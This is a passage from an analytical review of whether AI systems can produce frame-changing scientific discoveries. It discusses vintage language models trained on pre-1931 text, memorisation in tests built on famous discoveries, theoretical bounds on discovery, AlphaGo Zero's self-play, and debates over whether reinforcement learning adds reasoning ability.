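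However, these studies measure novelty by how unlikely a combination is. A paper that discards the ether could cite exactly the same journals as one that defends it. Einstein's 1905 paper cited no earlier papers, so a method that compares references could not have classified it. The studies show that unusual combinations are often valuable, which is encouraging for language models, but they cannot show how often the valuable papers changed a frame.

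Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built a system that shows how far combination can go. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring ideas, such as a training technique or a way of evaluating results. The system gave each of the 3,353,896 possible sets of three ideas two scores. C estimates how plausibly the three ideas would appear together in a paper, and U estimates how unlikely existing researchers are to think of the combination, given what they have already published. The system puts both scores on a common scale and ranks the sets by (1 − β)C + βU, so a larger β favours sets that researchers are less likely to propose. Artiles and colleagues used β = 0.7.

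They also built a version using only pre-2025 data and had it select less than 1% of the possible combinations. Its selection contained combinations that appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance, and strictly novel combinations at up to 3.24 times that rate. This is decent evidence that the system can find promising research before people do it. But each combination consists of ideas from the existing literature, and the plausibility score is based on what researchers have combined before. If all 273 ideas depended on the same mistaken premise, a strange combination of three of them would normally depend on it too.

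In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) argues, against the sceptic, that special relativity required "abandoning, not recombining" the existing framework. That seems too strong, because Einstein did both. An idea that combines existing parts also changes the frame if it means some earlier rule no longer holds. Kekulé did not invent rings or carbon atoms, but his proposal let chemists consider molecules they had previously ruled out.

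The distinction between a new frame and a new combination is therefore a matter of degree, and it can be drawn only relative to a frame that someone has described. A system that works by recombination is not necessarily confined to the old frame. Some of its combinations may contradict a rule that everyone in the field accepts, but they can change the frame only if the system and its users don't reject them for that reason. Boden observed in 2009 that computers could produce new combinations indefinitely, but that the hard part was finding the valuable ones, because computers lacked people's knowledge of the world. Language models have much more of that knowledge, but if they judge ideas by how closely they resemble published work, they will tend to discard the combinations that would have changed the frame.

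### An experiment with hidden names

An experiment in an appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* suggests that famous examples could be a very misleading test of whether a model can recognize a change of frame. The researchers gave an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, which OpenAI had released in 2025, five pairs of competing theories and asked which theory in each pair was the reinterpretation. Three pairs came from the history of science, and the researchers constructed the other two.

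The model saw each pair of theories in three forms. The first used the usual names for everything. The second replaced them with meaningless names but kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data. The third removed the statistics as well. The researchers repeated each pair twelve times in each form, varying the order of the two theories, which gave 60 trials per form, and guessing would score 50%.

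| Pair of theories | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust, as the reason distant supernovae look faint | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names hidden, the model did no better than guessing overall. Relativity was the exception. The paper's explanation is that the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is γ with the speed of light set to 1, is recognizable whatever its quantities are called. Relativity also raised the overall score. Without it, the model was right in only 17 of the 48 trials with hidden names, or about 35%.

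The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as though it were recalling the answer instead of judging the theories. That would make any test on a famous discovery unreliable, because a model that has read the history can give the right answer without being able to work it out. Hiding the names does not reliably fix this, since the mathematics may still reveal which discovery it is, and removing the mathematics also removes most of the problem the model is meant to solve. The format also helps the model a lot, because it presents two theories side by side and states that one is a reinterpretation of the other, which no one could have told a physicist in 1904.

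Memory is probably not the whole explanation, because the model's score also fell from 83% to 25% on the two constructed pairs, which it can hardly have read about in a history of science. Names also convey what quantities mean, so a human physicist might struggle too if asked to compare two theories whose quantities had arbitrary labels. Other research has found that changing only the names in school arithmetic problems affects models' accuracy. The answer key may also be debatable. Dark energy and grey dust make different predictions about very distant supernovae, so neither is obviously the other theory with less structure.

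The sixty trials are also only twelve repetitions of five problems, so one unusual problem can change the total a lot, as relativity did. The model was small even when OpenAI released it, and much stronger ones now exist. The paper does not claim that the result extends beyond these five episodes. The result is a good reason to distrust success on famous discoveries, but very weak evidence about what the best current models can do.

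Wolf suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data, to see whether it starts to produce the right questions. He concedes that this is hard when developers train models on almost everything people have written. Someone must also find a suitable discovery before it enters the next model's training data. The alternative is to choose an old discovery and train a model only on text from before it.

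## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. It cannot have memorized a discovery made after that date, which removes the main doubt about tests on famous discoveries. It is also a hard test of the hope that AI systems could work free of old frames, because its training text contains only the old ones. A clear success would therefore be strong evidence for that hope. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model might just have been too weak, and all vintage models so far have been weak.

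### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the best-known version of the test at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026. According to the transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he would train an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis meant this as a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He thought current systems would clearly fail and that one able to pass was still a few years away.

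A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because the training data would include Einstein's first step beyond Newton's theory of gravity. In 1907 he realized that a person in free fall feels no gravity, so gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small enough region, and he published the idea soon afterwards. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. But a 1906 cutoff would better test whether a model could take the first step itself.

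Besides a training cutoff, a fair test needs someone other than the developers to choose the discovery and keep it secret, so that nobody can tune the system for it. The system also needs some account of the problem scientists faced at the time, but people who know the answer will tend to emphasize the clues that turned out to matter. The system should be able to request experiments, and experts could supply any result that was obtainable in the period and refuse requests that needed later equipment. It should be tested on several discoveries, because one success might be luck.

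The standard for passing such a test is not obvious. If the answer only has to be formally equivalent to the historical theory, a system could pass the test for special relativity by reproducing Lorentz's ether theory, which has the same equations but keeps the old frame. A system could also fail by finding a different theory that was just as good. Judges would have to examine both the system's equations and the assumptions it gave up.

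### A physics test for a model from before 1900

Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) attempted a small version of this test. Hla trained GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model, on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text and gave it four physics problems. His prompts listed the suspect assumptions. This gave the model a lot of help, because much of Einstein's achievement was seeing which assumption to abandon.

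GPT-1900 had occasional successes, but Hla himself doubts how much they show, and other results also give good reason for caution. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested the base version of GPT-1900 on a standard set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It answered 23.9% of the harder questions correctly, while guessing would give about 25%. A model at this level might occasionally produce a sentence that sounds like modern physics without being able to reason its way to it. Hla also taught GPT-1900 to follow instructions using answers that modern language models had written freely, which could have introduced some later knowledge.

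Hla also found that GPT-1900 favoured classical concepts, and that extra training on physics texts from the period seemed to strengthen the preference. If this result is right, having no career to protect was not enough to free the model from the classical frame. The result also suggests a trade-off. A model needs to know a lot of physics to find errors in current theories, but the training that supplies this knowledge also makes the standard concepts more likely to appear in its answers.

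A preference for classical concepts isn't necessarily stubbornness. Classical physics had an excellent record in 1900, and most physicists then would probably have answered Hla's questions in classical terms too. The model was also so small that the extra training may have changed its vocabulary more than any judgement it had. Repeating the experiment with larger models would be more informative, because it could show whether a stronger model, given the same extra physics, gets better at arguing against the classical view when the evidence is against it. No vintage model has yet been good enough to make this worthwhile.

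### Talkie and its modern twin

The largest of these models for which there are good measurements is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 and described in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin on recent web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation, so any difference between the two should come from their training text.

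Talkie performed similarly to its twin on core tests of language understanding and numeracy but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poorly transcribed text and the mix of subjects in the old sources explain much of the rest.

They also tested whether vintage models could learn to program, a task far removed from the world of 1930. They showed the models a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly as they got larger. Their correct solutions were all either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign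 to a minus.

This suggests that talkie has some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. But the examples gave it the new frame, and it only had to work within that frame. That makes it more like the younger generation Planck described than the inventors of a new idea.

A further experiment measured how surprising later history was to talkie. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how many bits of information the model needed per byte of text:

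surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

A score of 1 means that the text was as hard for the model to predict as one coin toss per byte. Talkie's scores rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This confirms that the cutoff mostly worked. The scores are little help in judging whether Talkie could make a discovery, because a correct new theory would probably also be hard for it to predict.

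Talkie's forecasts look like extensions of the world described in its training text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) describes forecasts in which no second world war takes place and the world of 2026 is one of steamships and railways. Many people in 1930 would have forecast something similar, so they do not show that the model was more limited by the ideas of its period than people were at the time.

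Levine and colleagues propose asking vintage models for inventions that came after their cutoff. Their examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. They have not reported results on these. The patents would be a useful complement to relativity as a test, because an invention can succeed by combining known parts. They could show whether a model that fails to change a frame can at least do that.

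### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues tried to remove anything written after 1930 with a program that searched for phrases from the wrong period, but it missed some text. When a user asked an earlier, smaller version of talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version's answers also include some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from a modern book with the wrong date in its catalogue entry, or from a modern introduction to an old one.

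Post-training is a second way for modern influence to enter a model. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to hold a conversation using etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers, and finished with practice conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version talked in lists, as modern chatbots tend to. For a test of frames, this kind of influence may be worse than a stray fact about Roosevelt, because a modern judge might reward answers that reason in a modern way, and those answers would contain no date to reveal the problem.

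Luo and colleagues were stricter when they built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. In its instruction training, every answer had to come from a document of the period and use only words in the source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They then tested it and other vintage models with questions about historical events from 1700 to 2025. They removed questions that gave away the year or that a modern model could not answer, which left 1,744. They graded the answers by a strict standard, which required the right year and some correct information about the event, and a relaxed standard, which did not require the year.

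| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
| Training text | 22 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Cutoff | 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
| Harder school science questions | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| Events before the cutoff (strict) | 5.6% | 6.2% | 34.5% |
| Events after the cutoff (relaxed) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

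The science scores are for the base models, and the other scores are for versions trained to follow instructions. The models recalled few events from after their cutoff dates, but a low figure is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall events that it did read about. Talkie recalled 53.3% of earlier events by the relaxed standard, so its 0.9% on later ones, or about nine events, suggests that little later text leaked into its training data. The figures for the weaker models are much less informative.

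Even a small leak could ruin a test on physics. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that appear in many volumes. The library's records listed some of these under the date when the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. Scientific journals also appear in many volumes, so the same error could let in the volume that announced the discovery, and a test on wars and treaties might not reveal the leak.

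### Why failures so far mean little

Text from before 1931 exists only on paper, so a computer has to transcribe it from scans. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

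Unfamiliar language also contributes to the models' poor scores. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense reasoning test in the style of around 1800, keeping the tasks and difficulty as similar as they could. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The modern model was still clearly better, so style accounts for only part of the gap.

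The choice of text matters even more for a test on relativity. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13% comes from the collection of Royal Society papers. The text is also in English, as most of talkie's is, while Einstein and many of the physicists he answered wrote in German. A model trained on these sources would be tested on general relativity with little of the physics that led to it in its training data.

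In April, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early October. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would be much better than talkie but still far behind current systems, and the supply of old text is limited.

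Two vintage projects from October 2026 had other aims. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) built a Classical Chinese model for research on historical language and on cutoffs. *SciTBERT* (2026) trained a family of small models from scratch on scientific papers and patents, each on text up to the end of a different year. A series like this could eventually help with the test on recent discoveries that Wolf suggested, since modern papers are plentiful and need no scanning. But the SciTBERT models learn by filling in hidden words and are not designed to write and defend a theory.

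For now, the models most likely to pass an Einstein test were trained on text that contains the answer, and models trained only on earlier text are too weak for a serious attempt. Much of the debate therefore rests on theoretical arguments about what language models could ever do.

### Zahavy's argument that models cannot make the jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a better vintage language model would still fail. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to a friend. The diagram shows a jump from experience to a set of axioms, then logical steps from the axioms to consequences one can check against experience. Zahavy claims that language models can manage the logical steps but are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

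He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case: this fuse has blown, so the lamp on its circuit will go out. Induction infers a rule from many cases, such as lamps going out every time a fuse blew. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result: the lamp has gone out, so perhaps a fuse has blown. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. Abduction may propose a cause or a rule that nobody has thought of before.

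Zahavy first argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because there was almost nothing wrong with the predictions of Newton's theory. The theory uses mass in two ways. Gravitational mass, m_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls a body, and inertial mass, m_i, determines how hard the body is to accelerate. A falling body therefore accelerates at

a = (m_g / m_i) g

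where g is the strength of gravity. All bodies fall alike only if m_g / m_i is the same for all of them, and by Einstein's time experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory accommodated the result without explaining it. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. It might have added Vulcan and stopped there.

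Deduction does not help either, according to Zahavy, because it needs axioms to start from and the axioms were missing. He concedes that a modern language model could plausibly notice that Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, and could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions of 1915. It might even have avoided a mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they rejected nearly the right equations because they wrongly believed that these would not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity.

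The remaining form of reasoning is abduction, which Einstein used when he imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at once, exactly as if they were falling. Einstein concluded that being in the accelerating box was equivalent to being at rest in a gravitational field, which explained why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Zahavy thinks that this step depended on simulating a physical experience, which a system trained only on text cannot do. He proposes giving AI systems world models, which are simulated environments where they can act and see what happens.

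The argument that fitting the data better would not have led to general relativity is convincing. The argument about language models is less so, because a model that learns by prediction is not necessarily limited to predictions of the same kind. A person who learned to reason from books can still apply that reasoning to a question the books never raised. Zahavy himself cites the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a hidden rule from a few examples, as a test of abductive reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version of the puzzles. Zahavy answers that the puzzles leave out the physical simulation. The claim that language models can't jump then depends mainly on whether the simulation has to be physical.

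It's not clear that Einstein needed anything beyond words. A few sentences can explain the accelerating box, and a reader can work out from them what the physicist would see. Zahavy's evidence to the contrary comes largely from Einstein's own recollections, and from one discovery by one unusual person. The conflict Zahavy describes between Maxwell and Newton was also a signal that something needed fixing, though he says there was no such signal. A system that found the conflict could propose many sets of axioms and deduce the consequences of each, but in practice there would be far too many sets to try.

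Zahavy suggests that scientists narrow the search with strong convictions about how the world should be, such as Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the sun belonged at the centre. The writer Ian Leslie adds Michael Faraday, whose Christian belief in an orderly creation led him to expect that apparently separate forces would turn out to be connected. If they are right, a useful newcomer is one with strong assumptions that the field does not share, rather than one with no assumptions. Such convictions also lead people astray. Kepler spent years trying to fit the planets' orbits around a nested set of regular solids. But it might be more productive to give different AI systems different convictions and let them compete than to look for a system with none.

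Hassabis's test would not settle the matter, because the falling observer was already in print by 1911. A language model that passed might have done mostly what Zahavy concedes it could do. Zahavy also limits his remedy to the physical sciences. Computer science would involve a different kind of experience. For a system doing alignment research, it might consist of running experiments on other models, which doesn't require a physical simulation.

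### How training data limits discovery

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, also regard discovery as a matter of bold guesses, but they treat it as something a language model does with a certain probability and ask how the training data limits that probability.

Their theory uses a result in statistics called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 belong to species that appear only once in her notes. The chance that the next bird will belong to a species she has not seen is about 20%. If no species appeared only once, she would have reason to think she had seen nearly everything. Similarly, Uzunoglu and colleagues use μ, the share of a model's training data made up of facts that appear exactly once, to estimate how much remains unseen. They call these facts monofacts.

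Earlier work by Kalai and Vempala had used μ to explain why language models make things up. If a model's probabilities match the world reasonably well, it must give some probability to statements it has not seen, and most of those are false. That work assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be true, which left practically no room for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop this assumption. They posit a frontier of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Beyond the frontier is a vast number of arbitrary statements, almost all false. Leaving out small terms that shrink as the data grows, the probability D that a model's output is a discovery then satisfies

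α(1 − ρ)(μ − e) ≤ D ≤ β(μ + e)

Here e measures how badly the model's probabilities match the world, and ρ is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. For example, if μ is 20%, β is 10% and e is close to zero, at most 2% of outputs will be discoveries. On the frontier, the ratio of discoveries to false statements is at most β/(1 − β), so with β at 10% the model would produce at least nine false statements for each discovery.

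To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models on known materials and asked them for chemical formulas with given properties. The correct answers had entered a materials database only after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers varied the share of training data that came from combinations of elements appearing just once, from 0 to 100%. As this share rose, the models found more of the new materials. The same happened when the models proposed edits to DNA sequences. Letting the models reason more led to more discoveries but didn't remove the effect, which also remained when the researchers held the number of different element combinations fixed.

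On unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, the model's false answers increased along with its discoveries, as the theory predicts. Training on DNA alone did little to help the models discover materials, but when they also trained on materials, DNA data with more monofacts generally helped. This is a little like the outsiders in biomedicine, who applied what they knew to a subfield's own problems.

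When the model went through the same data three or five times in the second stage of training, the number of discoveries no longer rose with the share of monofacts. This may be a problem for vintage models, because old text is scarce and developers are tempted to reuse it. TypewriterLM, for example, went through its corpus about 2.6 times. But pretraining on a whole library is very different from further training on a few thousand formulas, so the comparison is only suggestive.

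The theory has a more serious limitation for the question of frames, because it assumes that everything in the training data is true. A new material adds to what chemists know without contradicting it, whereas a new frame implies that many published statements are mistaken. The physics literature of 1904, for example, was full of claims about the ether. A model that accepted those claims would be more likely to place relativity among the arbitrary falsehoods, where the theory leaves almost no room for discovery, than on the frontier. An ideal reader of the same literature might have given relativity a reasonable chance, so the theory could perhaps be extended to place it on the frontier. The experiments can't settle where relativity belongs, because the new materials combined known elements and the DNA edits changed sequences already on record.

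The bound also applies to each output separately, so it does not limit what a system can find over many attempts. If 2% of outputs are discoveries, a hundred independent attempts will include at least one discovery about 87% of the time. Someone or something then has to distinguish it from the falsehoods. A laboratory can test a new material by making it and measuring its properties, but it is much less clear what could test a new frame.

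## Systems that learn from checked results: board games and mathematics

In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program can test an idea by playing it out. DeepMind used this to build AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without absorbing any of human players' assumptions. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that the program started from random play and saw no human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

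### Learning Go from the rules

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. People have played the game for thousands of years and have recorded what they know in proverbs, books and standard openings. DeepMind's Go programs before AlphaGo Zero began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that they wanted a method that did not need human knowledge, because for some problems that knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

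AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability p for every possible move and a number v, between −1 and 1, that estimates who will win. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. The network's parameters are random at first, so the first games are nonsense.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions a move has led to so far. U is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it.
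3. The program counts how many simulations went through each move, turns the counts into a new set of probabilities π, and uses these to choose its move.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large.
6. The new network replaces the current best one if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against it.

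The first part of the formula in step 5 is smallest when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second is smallest when its move probabilities match those of the search. The network therefore learns to predict without searching what the search took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from better predictions. The program also adds noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that it occasionally tries moves to which the network gives low probabilities.

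To see what human examples would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in a large archive of human games. It was right in about 60% of positions, a record at the time, and it predicted professionals' moves and the winners of their games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day, so predicting experts more accurately no longer meant playing better.

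That comparison is between pure imitation and pure practice, but language models usually get some of each. A closer parallel is AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then improved by the same kind of self-play. It beat the strongest human professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. Starting from human games may have weakened Master, but it is hard to tell by how much because Master also relied on features its developers had designed by hand. The human start clearly did not keep Master at the human level, which is perhaps the more encouraging result for AI research assistants, since practically all of them start from human text.

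### What AlphaGo Zero kept and what it dropped

Go players learn standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board, called joseki. AlphaGo Zero found five common human joseki by itself. After ten hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion of the opponent's corner, which is also common among professionals. The program later replaced this form of the invasion with a new variation. It also learned the usual ideas about territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. It was late to learn ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns.

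The same thing happened in chess when DeepMind applied the method there with a program called AlphaZero. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could identify many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity, although it was trained without any human games. Much of what looks like inherited convention is therefore probably true of the game. A newcomer with no assumptions has to rediscover this knowledge, and in a field with slower experiments than Go, that could take longer than learning it from people who already know it.

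AlphaGo Zero worked within the existing frame of Go. DeepMind gave the program the rules and the scoring, which settled what counted as a problem and a solution and left only the methods open. The program still dropped some joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals had trusted, because lost games counted against a joseki regardless of how many books recommended it.

### What human players learned from the programs

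Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo's moves made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether other professionals had changed too. They used KataGo, a later superhuman program, to compare each of more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021 with the best alternative. The quality of human play had been nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The estimates account for differences between players, so the rise is unlikely to be due to better players replacing worse ones. Existing professionals seem to have changed their minds, the opposite of what Planck's principle would suggest.

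Shin and colleagues also recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. These novel moves had been coming later and later in games, as expected with a growing archive, but after 2016 they suddenly came earlier. Their quality also improved. Before the AI programs arrived, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves, allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09.

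Memorizing the programs' moves cannot fully explain the players' improvement. Their play also improved among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's first choice, in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations, and after move 20, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence that no one has played before. A more awkward problem is that an AI program, KataGo, evaluated the play. Players who picked up an AI style would score better partly for that reason, although KataGo is, going by its record, a much better judge of Go than any person. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs.

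In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess ideas from AlphaZero that people did not have and teach them to grandmasters. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. For each chosen position, they compared the activity z⁺ along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with the activity z⁻ along a worse line. They then looked for the simplest v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Such a concept increases along the good plan but not along the bad one.

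The researchers kept only those of these directions that improved a weaker version of the program when it studied example positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because internal activity from human games could describe them just as well as activity from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, first solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. All four improved, but one only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for strange moves. A control group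 that studied equally strange positions unrelated to the concepts would have helped to rule out the second possibility.

The puzzles give some idea of what it means to lack a field's assumptions. In one, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king. Most strong players would press the attack, but AlphaZero moves the queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. In another, it prepares to give up its queen for two lesser pieces with no immediate gain. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that human players approach a position with rules of thumb, such as the three "golden rules" of the opening (control the centre, develop the pieces, get the king to safety), while AlphaZero learns its own way of judging which ideas matter in a given position. It also reports that after the lesson the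 grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because the other plan was more familiar.

Schut and colleagues also raise a less flattering explanation of AlphaZero's freedom, which is that the program can calculate far more than a person can and never gets tired. A human player who ignored king safety without being able to calculate the consequences would mostly lose, so the golden rules may be good advice for humans rather than errors that a fresh mind would correct. The ideas were also less alien than they first appear. One concept counts as recombination by the standards used for scientific ideas, since the researchers note that its elements were all known from other contexts and that the surprise was in combining them in these positions.

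### Whether rewards give a language model new abilities

Developers now train language models in a similar way, on problems where a computer can check the answer. The model writes out its reasoning and a solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded reasoning more likely. If this worked as it did in Go, a model could learn to reason in ways not found in the human text it was trained on.

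In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that it does not. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

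A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. Its average score is 2%, but with 256 attempts it has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99%, chance of solving any given problem at least once. Training then raises the chance per attempt to 90% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four. The average score rises to 54%, but the model can now solve at most six of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

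Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems that it had occasionally answered correctly, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. The base model would also have been fairly likely to produce the trained model's solutions, though this check used only two problems. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding reasoning it could already produce, but adds nothing fundamentally new. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did add something new. This is the opposite of what happened in Go, where practice went further than imitation.

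Part of the difference may be in how the two methods explore. AlphaGo Zero's search regularly finds better moves than its network would have suggested, and the network is then trained towards those moves. The usual training for language models has no such search and rewards only what the model happens to write. If none of its attempts at a problem succeeds, every reward is zero and it learns nothing from that problem. Yue and colleagues suspect that the causes include poor exploration of the enormous space of possible texts and a lack of interaction with an environment over many steps. AlphaGo Zero also had far more practice. Its three-day version played 4.9 million games, while one of the programming models had trained on 12,000 problems.

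Treating whatever a base model can produce as a fixed boundary is also a problem, because what it can produce depends on how many attempts it gets. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network gave some tiny probability to every legal sequence of moves, so with enough attempts it could have produced all the play the program later learned. Yue and colleagues recognize this difficulty and answer that their base models succeeded within about a thousand attempts, which is a practical number. That is a fair reply for competition problems. But a base model might have a one-in-a-billion chance of solving an open research problem, and training that raised the chance to one in a hundred would in practice give it a new ability.

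*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (June 2026) takes the opposite view, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum usually presents problems in an order that lets success on easier ones prepare the model for harder ones. This addresses an obvious weakness of the training, that a model cannot learn from problems it never solves. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, address the same weakness by revealing parts of a worked solution during training. That may well extend what a model can do, but it does so by supplying more human reasoning.

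The 2025 result applied to the methods and fairly small models of its time, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change it. It seems to show that training with rewards can, and often does, make a model more reliable at what it could already do without giving it new abilities, but not that this is inevitable.

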